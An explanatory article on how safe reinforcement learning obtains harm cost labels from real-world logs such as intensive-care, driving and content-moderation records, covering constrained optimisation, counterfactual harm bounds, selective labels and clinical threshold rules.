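# Where safety cost labels come from when no simulator provides them

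## What is a safety cost label, and why do real logs lack one?

A safety cost label shows that harm occurred during a particular step or episode in recorded data, and sometimes how much. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains decision rules to earn reward while keeping harm under a limit, need these labels to train and test their methods. In a simulation, a line of code produces them. Hospitals, car companies and social media platforms keep very large records of real decisions, but the records have no column for harm, so anyone who wants to learn from these records has to infer the labels from something else.

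MIMIC, a research database of intensive-care records, has a table of nearly nine million rows for the drugs and fluids that patients receive. MIMIC's documentation, *The inputevents table*, gives the example of a patient who starts on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 18:20. The rate is 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per minute. At 18:25 the nurse raises it to 2, so the first row closes and a new one opens with a start time of 18:25, an end time of 20:00, the new rate, a new order number and a link to the original order. Other columns hold the caregiver's identifier, the patient's weight, the amount of drug in the bag and a status that explains why the delivery ended. None of the 25 columns is for harm. The status "Stopped" comes closest, but it means only that a caregiver ended the delivery, which happens when patients recover as well as when a drug does damage.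 The row would look the same whether doubling the dose saved this patient's kidneys or cut off the blood to their fingers.

Driving logs also lack safety cost labels. The data documentation from Waymo, the robotaxi company, describes scenarios that contain the position, velocity, heading and dimensions of each tracked vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist at each time step. An analyst can use these to reconstruct a lane change, including how hard the car behind braked, but would still have to decide whether it was dangerous.

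When online platforms remove or restrict a post, they file a statement with the European Union's DSA Transparency Database. The database's *API and Schema* lists fields for the restriction, its legal or contractual ground, whether detection was automatic, a free-text account of the facts, and a category. One category is "Illegal or harmful speech", but this is the platform's stated reason for acting, and nobody has to check whether a reader was harmed. Posts that the platform left alone have no entry.

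### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning divides activity into steps. At each step the decision-maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number for how well the task is going. For the patient above, the state includes blood pressure, laboratory results and the current dose, and the action is the next dose. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. An episode, which papers often call a trajectory, is one complete sequence of steps, such as a hospital stay or a drive.

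Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at every step, the cost. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the notation used here, the problem that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out is:

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

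Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the number of steps, E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce, and d is the budget. Many papers also give later steps less weight. The budget limits only the average cost per episode, so with d = 1, a policy may run nine episodes with zero cost and then a tenth with a cost of 10.

Many solvers turn this limit into a price. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the approach as replacing the constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones with adjusted rewards. The adjusted reward is r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward that the policy gives up for each unit of cost. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, use a typical update rule:

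λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the average cost in the latest batch of data and α is a small step size. Suppose d is 10 and α is 0.01. A batch with an average cost of 25 raises λ by 0.15, and λ keeps rising as long as the average cost stays above d. A batch that averages 6 lowers λ by 0.04, though never below zero. A risky overtake that earns 1 unit of reward for 1 unit of expected cost is worth making at λ = 0.5 but not at λ = 2.

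The multiplier λ can be very sensitive to cost near the budget d. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier is zero when average cost is just under d and jumps to its maximum when cost is just over, even if the cost estimates are exact. Small updates like the one above soften the jump, but the direction in which λ moves still depends on whether measured cost is above or below d. Measured cost is a sum of labels, so errors in the labels affect λ directly.

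### Learning from a fixed log

A learner inside a simulator can try a dose of 1.5 and see what happens. Offline learning instead trains a policy from a fixed log and takes no new actions, which is appealing because nobody wants a half-trained policy experimenting on real patients. But the learner then has to estimate from old data what would have happened under different actions, for example if the nurse had raised the rate to 1.5 instead of 2. If the log contains similar patients who received 1.5, the algorithm can base its estimate on them. If it doesn't, the algorithm has to extrapolate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, treats this as the fundamental difficulty of the field: the new policy visits situations and picks actions that differ from those in the data, and maximizing reward makes the mismatch worse.

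Missing cost labels are a separate problem on top of this one. Even for the dose that the nurse did give, the learner doesn't know whether the cost was 0 or 1. (Whether a bad outcome counts as harm done by the dose is a causal question in its own right.)

### How benchmarks produce the label

In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, the velocity tasks assign a cost of 1 when the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. Other tasks assign a cost for touching a pillar or entering a hazard area. According to the benchmark's *Safe Velocity* documentation page, the designers set the speed limit at half the top speed that a trained agent reached, so it doesn't reflect any risk of injury. The limits also changed between versions. The humanoid robot's fell from about 2.35 to 1.41, while the one-legged hopper's roughly doubled. A humanoid running at a speed of 2 would therefore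 get a cost of 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

The driving simulator MetaDrive works in a similar way. Its cost function, printed on the documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, checks in order whether the car has left the road, hit a vehicle, or hit an object, and returns 1.0 at the first check that succeeds. A car that leaves the road and hits something in the same step therefore gets a total cost of 1.0 for that step. The page also lists a cost of 1.0 for hitting a person, but the printed function has no branch for it. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) observes that simulators nearly always emit a cost only once the collision has begun, so the steps that led to it carry a label of 0.

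Still, the labels are complete and take no extra work to produce. Liu and colleagues used these two simulators and a third to build the standard datasets for offline safe learning, with more than 75,000 episodes across 38 tasks. Each dataset has an entry named "costs" alongside the usual states, actions and rewards, so every step an algorithm trains on has a known cost.

For real logs, someone would have to write an equivalent cost function, which Haroon and Fleming (2026) identify as the difficulty in *Certified Safety Curation*. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of driving, where a full cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other kind of unsafe behavior, and take account of all the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians. People also disagree about what is unsafe. Experts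 could instead label every step afterwards, but Gelo and colleagues consider that intractable at scale, which seems right for a table with nine million rows.

### What stands in for the missing label

People who work with real logs, or who design methods for them, fall back on these substitutes:

- Thresholds on recorded variables: *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), which uses data from real sepsis patients, counts how often blood oxygen or urine output falls below a set level.
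- Recorded events: a death, a crash or a successful appeal against a removed post becomes the cost.
- Human interventions: a supervisor or safety driver stops the system, and the stop marks the episode as unsafe.
- Later expert review: a clinician reads the chart, or an analyst watches the video, and judges whether harm occurred.
- Comparisons of two clips: a person picks the safer of two short recordings, and a model learns a safety score from many such choices.
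- Examples of unwanted behavior: Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, learn a cost for each step from a small set of bad episodes, such as drives that run red lights, as did the same researchers in *SafeMIL* (2025).
- Labels written by a model: *ShieldVLA* (2026) has a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, score robot behavior against a written rubric, with no manual cost labels.

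Much of the evidence for the newer methods still comes from simulators. Haroon and Fleming generate their clip comparisons from the benchmark's own cost function to keep labeler error out of the experiment. In Gelo and colleagues' driving test, the "expert" is a program that stops the episode when the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) is an exception because it also includes tests on feedback from real people. Experiments with a simulated labeler measure how well a method uses correct labels, but not how often a hurried reviewer would supply them, which is what matters for a hospital log.

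Labels written by a model deserve particular suspicion because they can look right for the wrong reason. *Seeing Before Colliding* plots a simulated race in which a model's danger score rises several steps before the simulator registers a collision, so the score appears to predict the crash. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines a score of this type, which compares each video frame with four captions about safe driving and four about danger and takes the difference in similarity. Across 130 collisions, the score did fall for about 20 steps before contact. But the fall was large (1.37 standard deviations) when obstacles were far away and too small to distinguish from zero when they were near, the reverse of what a hazard detector should show. Negating the "safe" captions barely changed the result. The score mostly tracked whether the frame still looked like a racecar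 on a track, the scene that the captions shared, and a car about to crash has often already turned away from that view.

A good policy would not have exposed the problem either. In a separate driving experiment, the model's output only scaled a bonus to the reward. Tetteh and Fleming replaced that output with a constant and found no detectable difference in the rate of catastrophes.

### Labels on steps and labels on episodes

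A step label identifies when harm occurred, while an episode label records only that it occurred somewhere in the sequence or that the total was too high. Interventions and recorded outcomes usually give episode labels. For example, a log may show that a patient died during a hospital stay or that a supervisor stopped a drive. These labels are much easier to collect, but they don't show which of perhaps hundreds of actions contributed to the harm, and inferring step costs from them requires further assumptions. Chirra and colleagues instead divide each episode into segments and ask an evaluator for one label per segment, which is "unsafe" if any state in it was unsafe. Shorter segments locate the harm more precisely but take more of the evaluator's time.

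Papers also define "unsafe episode" differently. Gelo and colleagues call an episode unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step, while Haroon and Fleming call it unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, which is 20 or 25 in their tasks. A drive with 15 costly steps would be unsafe under the first definition and safe under the second. The meaning of the budget d also depends on the type of label. With a yes/no label per episode, d = 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes may be harmful, whereas with step labels d limits the average total cost per episode.

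### Measuring how good the labels are

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 recorded stays, and a treatment decision did real harm in 50 of them. A simple rule based on blood pressure labels each stay. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Labeled harmless | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful stays that the rule labels harmful, which here is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless stays that it labels harmful, which is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Because harm is rare here, about 70% of the stays labeled harmful (95 of 135) were harmless. The labels give a harm rate of 13.5%, but the true rate is 5%. Under a budget of 10%, the clinicians' past behavior would appear to exceed the limit even though it meets it.

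Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The rule's labels are correct for 40 + 855 stays, or 89.5%. If the rule assigned its 135 "harmful" labels at random, about 82.9% of stays would still be labeled correctly (0.135 × 0.05 for harmful stays plus 0.865 × 0.95 for harmless ones). Kappa is therefore (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A rule that labeled every stay harmless would be correct more often, for 95% of stays, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be 0.

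Real logs usually lack the "truly harmful" column, so researchers instead compute kappa between two labelers, such as two physicians who read the same charts. Kappa is useful, but it can't replace sensitivity. If both physicians overlook the same slow kidney injury, their agreement on that case raises kappa.

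## When does a bad outcome count as harm done by a decision?

The invented hospital above had 50 stays in which a treatment decision did real harm. Before anyone can count such stays, they have to settle what the label records, and there are three candidates. A bad outcome is an event such as a death or a crash, whatever caused it. A bad decision is a choice that was unreasonable given what the decision-maker knew at the time. Harm in the counterfactual sense means that things would have gone better under another action. Ordinary cases pull them apart:

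| Case | Bad outcome | Bad decision | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies of an illness that no treatment could have stopped | Yes | No | No |
| A driver overtakes on a blind bend and the road happens to be empty | No | Yes | No |
| A doctor gives the recommended antibiotic, which sets off an allergy nobody knew about | Yes | No | Yes |
| A doctor picks the wrong antibiotic and the patient recovers a week late | No | Yes | Yes |

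Bad outcomes are the easiest to find in a log, but counting them all as costs penalizes a policy for some it can't prevent. Suppose 4% of a hospital's patients will die whatever anyone does, and the safety budget allows 5% to die. The unavoidable deaths add the same cost to every policy, so they don't affect which treatment looks safer, but they leave only one percentage point for deaths that treatment causes or fails to prevent. If the hospital starts admitting sicker patients and the unavoidable share rises to 6%, no policy can meet the budget, so the multiplier λ keeps rising and the policy gives up more and more reward.

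*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making, points out that outcomes depend partly on luck. Scoring decisions by outcomes is therefore defensible only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Labeling the decisions themselves avoids this problem but requires a key that lists the correct choice in each case, and the study could not produce a credible one under realistic conditions. A policy trained on such a key would also inherit the reviewers' standard, so a new dosing strategy that worked better than the current guidelines would still incur costs for departing from them.

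Counterfactual harm is closest to what people usually mean when they say that a decision hurt someone. As a cost, it counts only the difference that the policy's action made, but nobody can observe that difference.

### The harm rate

Statisticians define counterfactual harm with potential outcomes. Each patient has two of them: Y(1), the result with treatment, and Y(0), the result without. If 1 is a good result and 0 a bad one, treatment harms the patients who have Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. The harm rate is their share of the population:

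harm rate = Pr(Y(1) < Y(0))

A hospital log contains Y(1) for treated patients and Y(0) for untreated ones, but never both for the same patient. A randomized trial has the same gap. Because randomization makes the two groups comparable, the difference between their averages is a sound estimate of the average effect. But the harm rate depends on how the two outcomes pair up within each person. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an online experiment with an old and a new version of a page, where half of the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned half of the users from clickers into non-clickers and the other half from non-clickers into clickers.

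Trial data can still limit the possibilities. Suppose 80% of patients do well with treatment and 70% do well without it, and let h be the share that treatment harms. These patients do well only without treatment, so the share that does well either way is 70% − h. To reach 80% with treatment, another 10% + h must do well only with treatment. That leaves 20% − h who do badly either way, and since this share can't be negative, h can't exceed 20%. The two extremes look like this:

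| Type of patient | If nobody is harmed | If as many as possible are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 70% | 50% |
| Does well only with treatment | 10% | 30% |
| Does well only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 20% |
| Does badly either way | 20% | 0% |

Both columns produce identical trial results. With a 5% harm budget, the treatment could be well within the limit or four times over it, and enrolling another million patients would not show which.

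### Narrowing the range with patient characteristics

What can help is knowing more about each patient. Kallus derives the tightest possible bounds given a set of recorded characteristics X. Let μ₁(X) be the chance of a good outcome with treatment for people with those characteristics, and μ₀(X) the chance without it. Then:

lowest possible harm rate = average of max(0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X))

highest possible harm rate = average of min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))

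Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a fifth of the patients in the trial above are frail. Among frail patients, 20% do well with treatment and 30% do well without it. Among the others, 95% do well with treatment and 80% without. The overall figures are still 80% and 70%. The harm rate must lie between 10% and 30% among frail patients, and between 0% and 5% among the others. Weighting the groups by size gives a range of 2% to 10% for everyone, compared with 0% to 20% without the split. The lower bound is now above zero because a recognizable group does worse on average with treatment. If no such group exists, the lower bound stays at zero however many characteristics the hospital records.

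Kallus proves that the bounds meet, giving an exact harm rate, only if the outcome under at least one of the options is certain within essentially every group that the two policies treat differently. For example, if a disease is always fatal without treatment, treatment can't kill anyone who would otherwise have survived, so the harm rate is zero.

Kallus also applied the method to a real experiment on French job seekers, who received standard benefits, public counseling or private counseling. A good outcome was finding work within six months. Switching from private to public counseling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well have approved the switch. The data were compatible with no harm to anyone until the analysis included personal characteristics, which moved both the lower bound on the share of people harmed and its confidence limit above zero, so at least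 some people must have been worse off. The characteristics didn't predict employment very well, though, and the range narrowed only somewhat. The method can't identify which individuals were harmed, so it is better suited to checking total harm against a budget than to labeling single episodes.

These bounds assume that the recorded characteristics account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Trials satisfy this by design, but logs may not. The assumption is hard to meet for drug doses, since doctors tend to give higher doses to sicker patients.

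### Training a policy on estimated harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses the harm rate as a training signal. In its motivating example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps, and harm means doing worse than with medication. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but has an average harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives 18 + 11 = 29 and lowers the harm rate to 1/4. A policy that maximizes the total would still choose surgery at both steps.

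For each row of the log, the method estimates the harm rate of the recorded action a compared with a reference action a′, multiplies it by a penalty β, and subtracts the result from the outcome. It then trains a policy on the adjusted outcomes with a standard offline algorithm. Li and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing the outcome subject to a limit on harm, for a suitable limit. The estimated harm rate is therefore a cost label in the sense of the previous section, and β corresponds to λ.

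To get a single number where Kallus gets a range, they add an assumption about how the two potential outcomes vary together. In the version they use as their main example, both follow bell curves, and the harm rate for patients in state x is:

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under a, r′ and σ′ are the same for a′, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. We can estimate the means and standard deviations from the log, but not ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions, because no patient experiences both.

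The choice of ρ can matter a great deal. Suppose that an action improves the outcome by 1 unit on average and that both standard deviations are 2:

| Assumed ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

At ρ = 1 every patient gains exactly 1 unit, so the action harms no one. At ρ = −1 the patients who would do best under one action would do worst under the other. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a plausible range of values rather than trusting one, but the label then depends partly on an assumption.

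They tested the method on HIV treatment data from 8,916 synthetic patients, although they describe the dataset as real-world. Each patient had 60 monthly measurements, and there were four possible drug combinations, one of them the reference. A policy trained to ignore harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With β at 5 or 7, the harm-aware policies had harm rates between 0.065 and 0.113, a reduction of 58% to 76%. Their outcomes were between 4.90 and 5.25, or 13% to 19% lower, so the paper's description of "a comparable level of overall outcome" understates the drop. The past treatment policy did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

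There are two reasons to treat these harm figures cautiously. The harm rates used to score the policies come from the same kind of estimate that training penalized, so an error in the estimate could make the harm-aware policy look less harmful than it is. The check on ρ also looks incomplete. Since ρ is part of the formula, changing it should change the estimated harm of the comparison policies, yet the published values stay at exactly 0.268 and 0.383 for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The simulations are better evidence because the program can generate both outcomes for each person. In the simulations, the harm-aware policy had the lowest average harm of the four policies compared and the second-highest outcome.

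### Is "worse than the baseline" the right test?

Whether a bad outcome counts as harm done by an action depends on what the action is compared with. When a nurse doubled a patient's norepinephrine, the increase may have caused the patient to lose fingers they would have kept at the lower rate, but it may also have saved them from dying if the drug had been stopped. The increase gets a cost of 1 if the baseline is staying at the lower rate and 0 if the baseline is stopping the drug.

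A hospital can limit this arbitrariness by choosing the baseline before anyone looks at the results. Current practice is a natural candidate, and Li and colleagues extend their definition to allow a whole reference policy in place of a single action. But current practice may be harmful. In their HIV data, the past treatment policy had a higher estimated harm rate than choosing drugs at random. If that policy were the baseline, repeating it would count as harmless by definition.

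The test also ignores people who would do better without the baseline. In the four-patient example, switching to medication at the second step lowers the total outcome by 1, so at least one patient does worse because of the switch. That patient adds nothing to the harm rate because medication is the reference. A policy that always picks the baseline has a harm rate of zero however many people it leaves untreated. One reply is that the reward already counts the missed benefit, so the cost need not count it again. That works if the reward and the cost measure the same kind of thing, but less well if the reward is, say, the hospital's throughput. Kallus proposes measuring the share of people who receive whichever of the two options is worse for them. This measure treats both options alike and needs no baseline, but data generally can't determine its value either.

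A deeper objection concerns patients whom no one can tell apart. Suppose a treatment helps 30% of patients and harms 20%, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, and nothing in the chart shows who belongs to which group. A doctor can protect the 20% only by also withholding the treatment from the 30% it would help. The doctor can then act only on the average effect for each recognizable group, and adding a penalty for harm pushes the policy away from the treatment that gives each patient the best chance. Kallus answers that a change with no average effect can still leave a sizable group worse off, which matters for fairness and for how people respond to the change. Both positions seem right for different purposes. The group average is usually the better guide for choosing one patient's dose, but the number of people who end up worse off matters in its own right when deciding whether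 to impose a new system on people who didn't ask for it.

Some other difficulties are easier to handle. The harm rate counts a slightly longer recovery and a death equally, so Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which averages the size of the loss. If two drugs would both destroy a patient's kidneys, comparing them only with each other makes neither count as harmful. Someone who notices this problem can fix it by adding "no drug" as a baseline.

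### What the logged decision hides

A log shows only the outcome of the decision that was made. If a patient loses fingers on a high dose of norepinephrine, the log doesn't show what a lower dose would have done. It also doesn't show whether a car would have stopped by itself if the safety driver hadn't braked for a cyclist, or whom a post would have hurt if the platform hadn't removed it.

In the driving and moderation examples, the missing outcome is the harm that the label should record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where the problem occurs, including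 medical testing, credit and social media moderation.

A constrained policy is unsafe if it relies on cost estimates that are too low for risky actions. For example, moderators tend to leave up milder posts, so the recorded cost of leaving a post up comes mostly from those. A learner that applies this cost to the posts that moderators removed will probably underestimate the harm of restoring them.

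D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student while consulting for a small-loans company. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the system was right. When it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record, so the log could not test the system's decision.

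Suppose moderators removed 300 of 1,000 posts, and later review finds that 20 of the 700 left up did harm. A new policy would restore 60 of the removed posts and leave the other decisions unchanged. Its harm rate would be 2% if all 60 restored posts are harmless and 8% if all of them do harm. If the budget is 5%, we can't tell from the log whether the policy is acceptable.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients who they believe won't recover, and the patients then die. Withdrawal always looks harmful if every death counts as a cost, and never does if the analyst assumes that these patients had no chance. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to use expert judgment to estimate what chance they had. Of 2,391 patients at one center, 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support or from organ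 failure or another arrest, so nobody could observe whether they would have woken up with full treatment. Small groups from a panel of 38 experts reviewed each of these cases, and each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued.

In 48% of cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1%. All of them put it below 1% in 36% of cases, and at 1% or more in the other 16%. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders. All of the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have influenced their estimates. The study shows that it is unsafe to assume that all these patients were beyond help, but it can't show how many would have recovered.

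Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, trained prediction models on a very similar group of patients from the same center. One model was trained only on patients with known outcomes, while another was also trained to match experts' estimates closely. The two were equally good at ranking who would recover among patients with known outcomes. For patients whose outcomes were unknown, the first model's predicted chance of recovery differed from the experts' average by a mean of 41 percentage points, and the second model's by 5. Standard tests use only known outcomes, so they could easily fail to detect this difference. But matching the experts closely made the predicted probabilities less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The second model's mean squared error on these patients was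 0.407, against 0.116 for the first, and a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A version trained to match the experts less closely had an error of 0.230 and differed from them by 12 points.

### Remedies and what they assume

Statistical corrections try to infer the hidden outcomes from similar cases with visible ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that recorded information explains which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Shen and colleagues note that decisions to withdraw life support depend on the same judgment about recovery that the model is supposed to make, and perhaps on things that doctors notice at the bedside and never write down. If the decision-maker saw information missing from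 the log, the 2026 paper offers bounds instead of an exact answer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that when people decide by predicting the outcome, some cases have almost no chance of a label. For instance, a platform that removes every explicit death threat has no comparable posts from which to estimate what such threats do.

Agreement among experts can serve as evidence in such cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes that when many decision-makers consistently refuse a certain type of case, their agreement can be used to fill in the missing labels. This is reasonable if they agree because of their expertise. But doctors who trained on the same pessimistic statistics would also agree with each other, and their patients' deaths after withdrawal of life support would seem to confirm those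 statistics.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers as a natural experiment. Lenient judges' decisions reveal outcomes that strict judges' decisions would have hidden. This works only if cases are assigned to judges nearly at random and the judge affects the outcome only through the decision. A shared queue of reported posts might meet these conditions, but a hospital that sends its sickest patients to its most experienced doctors would not. The method also reveals nothing about the outcomes of cases that every decision-maker refuses.

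A deliberate experiment randomizes the assignment. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares people who decide with and without AI help. Suppose each group receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 700, and 70 borrowers default in one group but 50 in the other. Because assignment was random, both groups started with about the same number of would-be defaulters, so the second group must have refused about 20 more of them, even though nobody knows the total. The experiment measures this difference exactly, apart from sampling error. For an AI system that decides alone, it gives only a range, because the system may approve people whom both groups refused. D'Amour notes that pooling the two groups narrows this range.

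The method also assumes that a decision has the same effect however it was made, and that one person's outcome doesn't depend on decisions about others. The second assumption seems plausible for small loans, but much less so for moderation, where removing one post can change what other people write and read.

If none of these assumptions holds, the remaining options are to report the range or to collect more outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does both for tail risk, the average loss among the worst cases. It calculates the range of tail risks compatible with the observed outcomes, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the resources needed to collect it. Collecting more outcomes for the 60 restored posts above could mean leaving a few of the least worrying ones up and watching what happens. Stopping a driver from braking to see what happens would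 be much harder to justify.

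## What can clinical records supply as cost labels?

Hospital records contain far more measurements than most logs, so they offer several ways to make a cost label, which can give different results for the same patient. MIMIC's documentation describes a patient whose nurse raised the norepinephrine dose from 1 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). The rest of this example is invented. The patient has septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. In the first four hours the blood pressure recovers, but the patient passes little urine. Over the next four hours the nurse lowers the dose to 1.2, urine output returns to normal and the platelet count falls. By the next morning the dose is down to 0.4, but two fingertips have turned black. The patient loses both fingertips and goes home three weeks later.

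| Rule for the label | First 4 hours | Next 4 hours | Next morning | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organ-failure score gets worse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Urine output below 0.5 mL/kg/h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Norepinephrine above 1 µg/kg/min | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reviewer finds harm from care | – | – | – | 1 |
| Reviewer finds preventable harm | – | – | – | 0 or 1, depending on the reviewer |

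The damage to the fingertips is the only lasting harm, and only the reviewers' labels reflect it. The dose rule would assign the same two costs if the patient's fingers had been unharmed. With a budget of 1 per stay, this stay is over budget under the dose rule and within budget under every other labeling method.

### Thresholds on vital signs

The early systems that learned sepsis treatment from records penalized only death. Later ones often used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a worst possible total of 24. Researchers usually put this score in the reward, where no budget applies and a policy can trade damage at one step for recovery at another. SOFA is also an imperfect measure of harm because its cardiovascular points rise with the dose of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Starting treatment alone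 can therefore worsen the score.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* argues that a reward based on SOFA can't keep a patient safe at every step, so its system, OGSRL, adds explicit costs. The data are 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. At each step, the policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. The reward is 1/SOFA, and the costs come from two limits in clinical guidelines, oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL/kg/h. A separate constraint, the "guardian", keeps the policy close to combinations of patient state and treatment that occur in the records.

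Estimated mortality was 1.38% under OGSRL, compared with 6.32% under the clinicians' treatment, but these deaths were simulated. The simulation predicts a patient's next state from what happened to the most similar recorded patients who received similar treatment. It describes each patient with 13 variables, which don't include blood pressure, even though doctors set vasopressor doses mainly by blood pressure. Two patients can therefore have similar values for these variables when one is in much deeper shock. If the sicker patient received more of the drug and died, the simulation may attribute the death to the dose.

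The two thresholds are practical as labels because a program can apply them to every step of every stay. They are also reasonable warning signs, but neither would capture the lost fingertips. A patient whose kidneys failed years ago will also keep incurring the urine cost whatever the doctors do, and a policy that controls only fluids and vasopressors has limited influence over oxygen saturation.

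The thresholds also fail to rule out some very strange treatment. One comparison policy had the same two costs as OGSRL but no guardian. In the simulation it spent fewer steps below the thresholds than the clinicians did, so by its cost labels alone it was safer than they were. But its doses matched theirs at almost no steps, and its vasopressor dose changed about twelve times as much as theirs from one step to the next.

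### Does a high dose mean harm?

Another option is to base the cost on the dose. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) tried this with sepsis patients from MIMIC-III in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. A step incurred a cost of 1 if the patient received more than 2,000 mL of intravenous fluid in four hours, and another 1 if the vasopressor dose exceeded 1 µg/kg/min. They note that vasopressor doses above this level are linked to 90% mortality.

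That figure comes from *Norepinephrine* (Martin, Medam and colleagues, 2015), a retrospective study of 324 patients with septic shock in a single intensive-care unit. Overall, 48% of patients died, compared with 90% of those who received more than 1 µg/kg/min. High doses remained strongly associated with death (odds ratio 9.7) in an analysis that also identified age, platelet count and urine output as risk factors, but Martin and colleagues warn about other, unmeasured differences between patients.

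The most obvious of these is how severe the shock was. Doctors keep raising the dose until the blood pressure responds, so the highest doses go to patients whose blood pressure barely responds. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity. It can make a helpful treatment look deadly, as in this invented example of 200 patients:

| | Deaths on a high dose | Deaths on a lower dose |
|---|---|---|
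| Moderately ill | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Gravely ill | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All patients | 61 of 90 (68%) | 36 of 110 (33%) |

Here the high dose saves lives in both groups, but most of the people who receive it are gravely ill, so its overall death rate is twice as high. If an analyst saw only the bottom row and labeled high doses as a cost, a policy might learn to avoid them. Giving everyone the lower dose would raise the number of deaths from 97 to 110.

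Auchet, Regnier and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome of patients with septic shock and high-dose vasopressor therapy*, studied 106 patients at a hospital in Nancy who had received at least 1 µg/kg/min of a vasopressor for an hour or more. Within 28 days, 60% had died. By day 90, 69 had died, and doctors had withheld or withdrawn care in 32 of those cases, so some of the mortality reflects those decisions. Six patients had dead tissue in their fingers or limbs, and three had bowel damage from a lack of blood. Shock alone can cause such damage, but even if the drug caused all of it, a cost label on every high dose would be wrong for at least 97 of the 106 patients, unless the drug also caused other kinds of harm.

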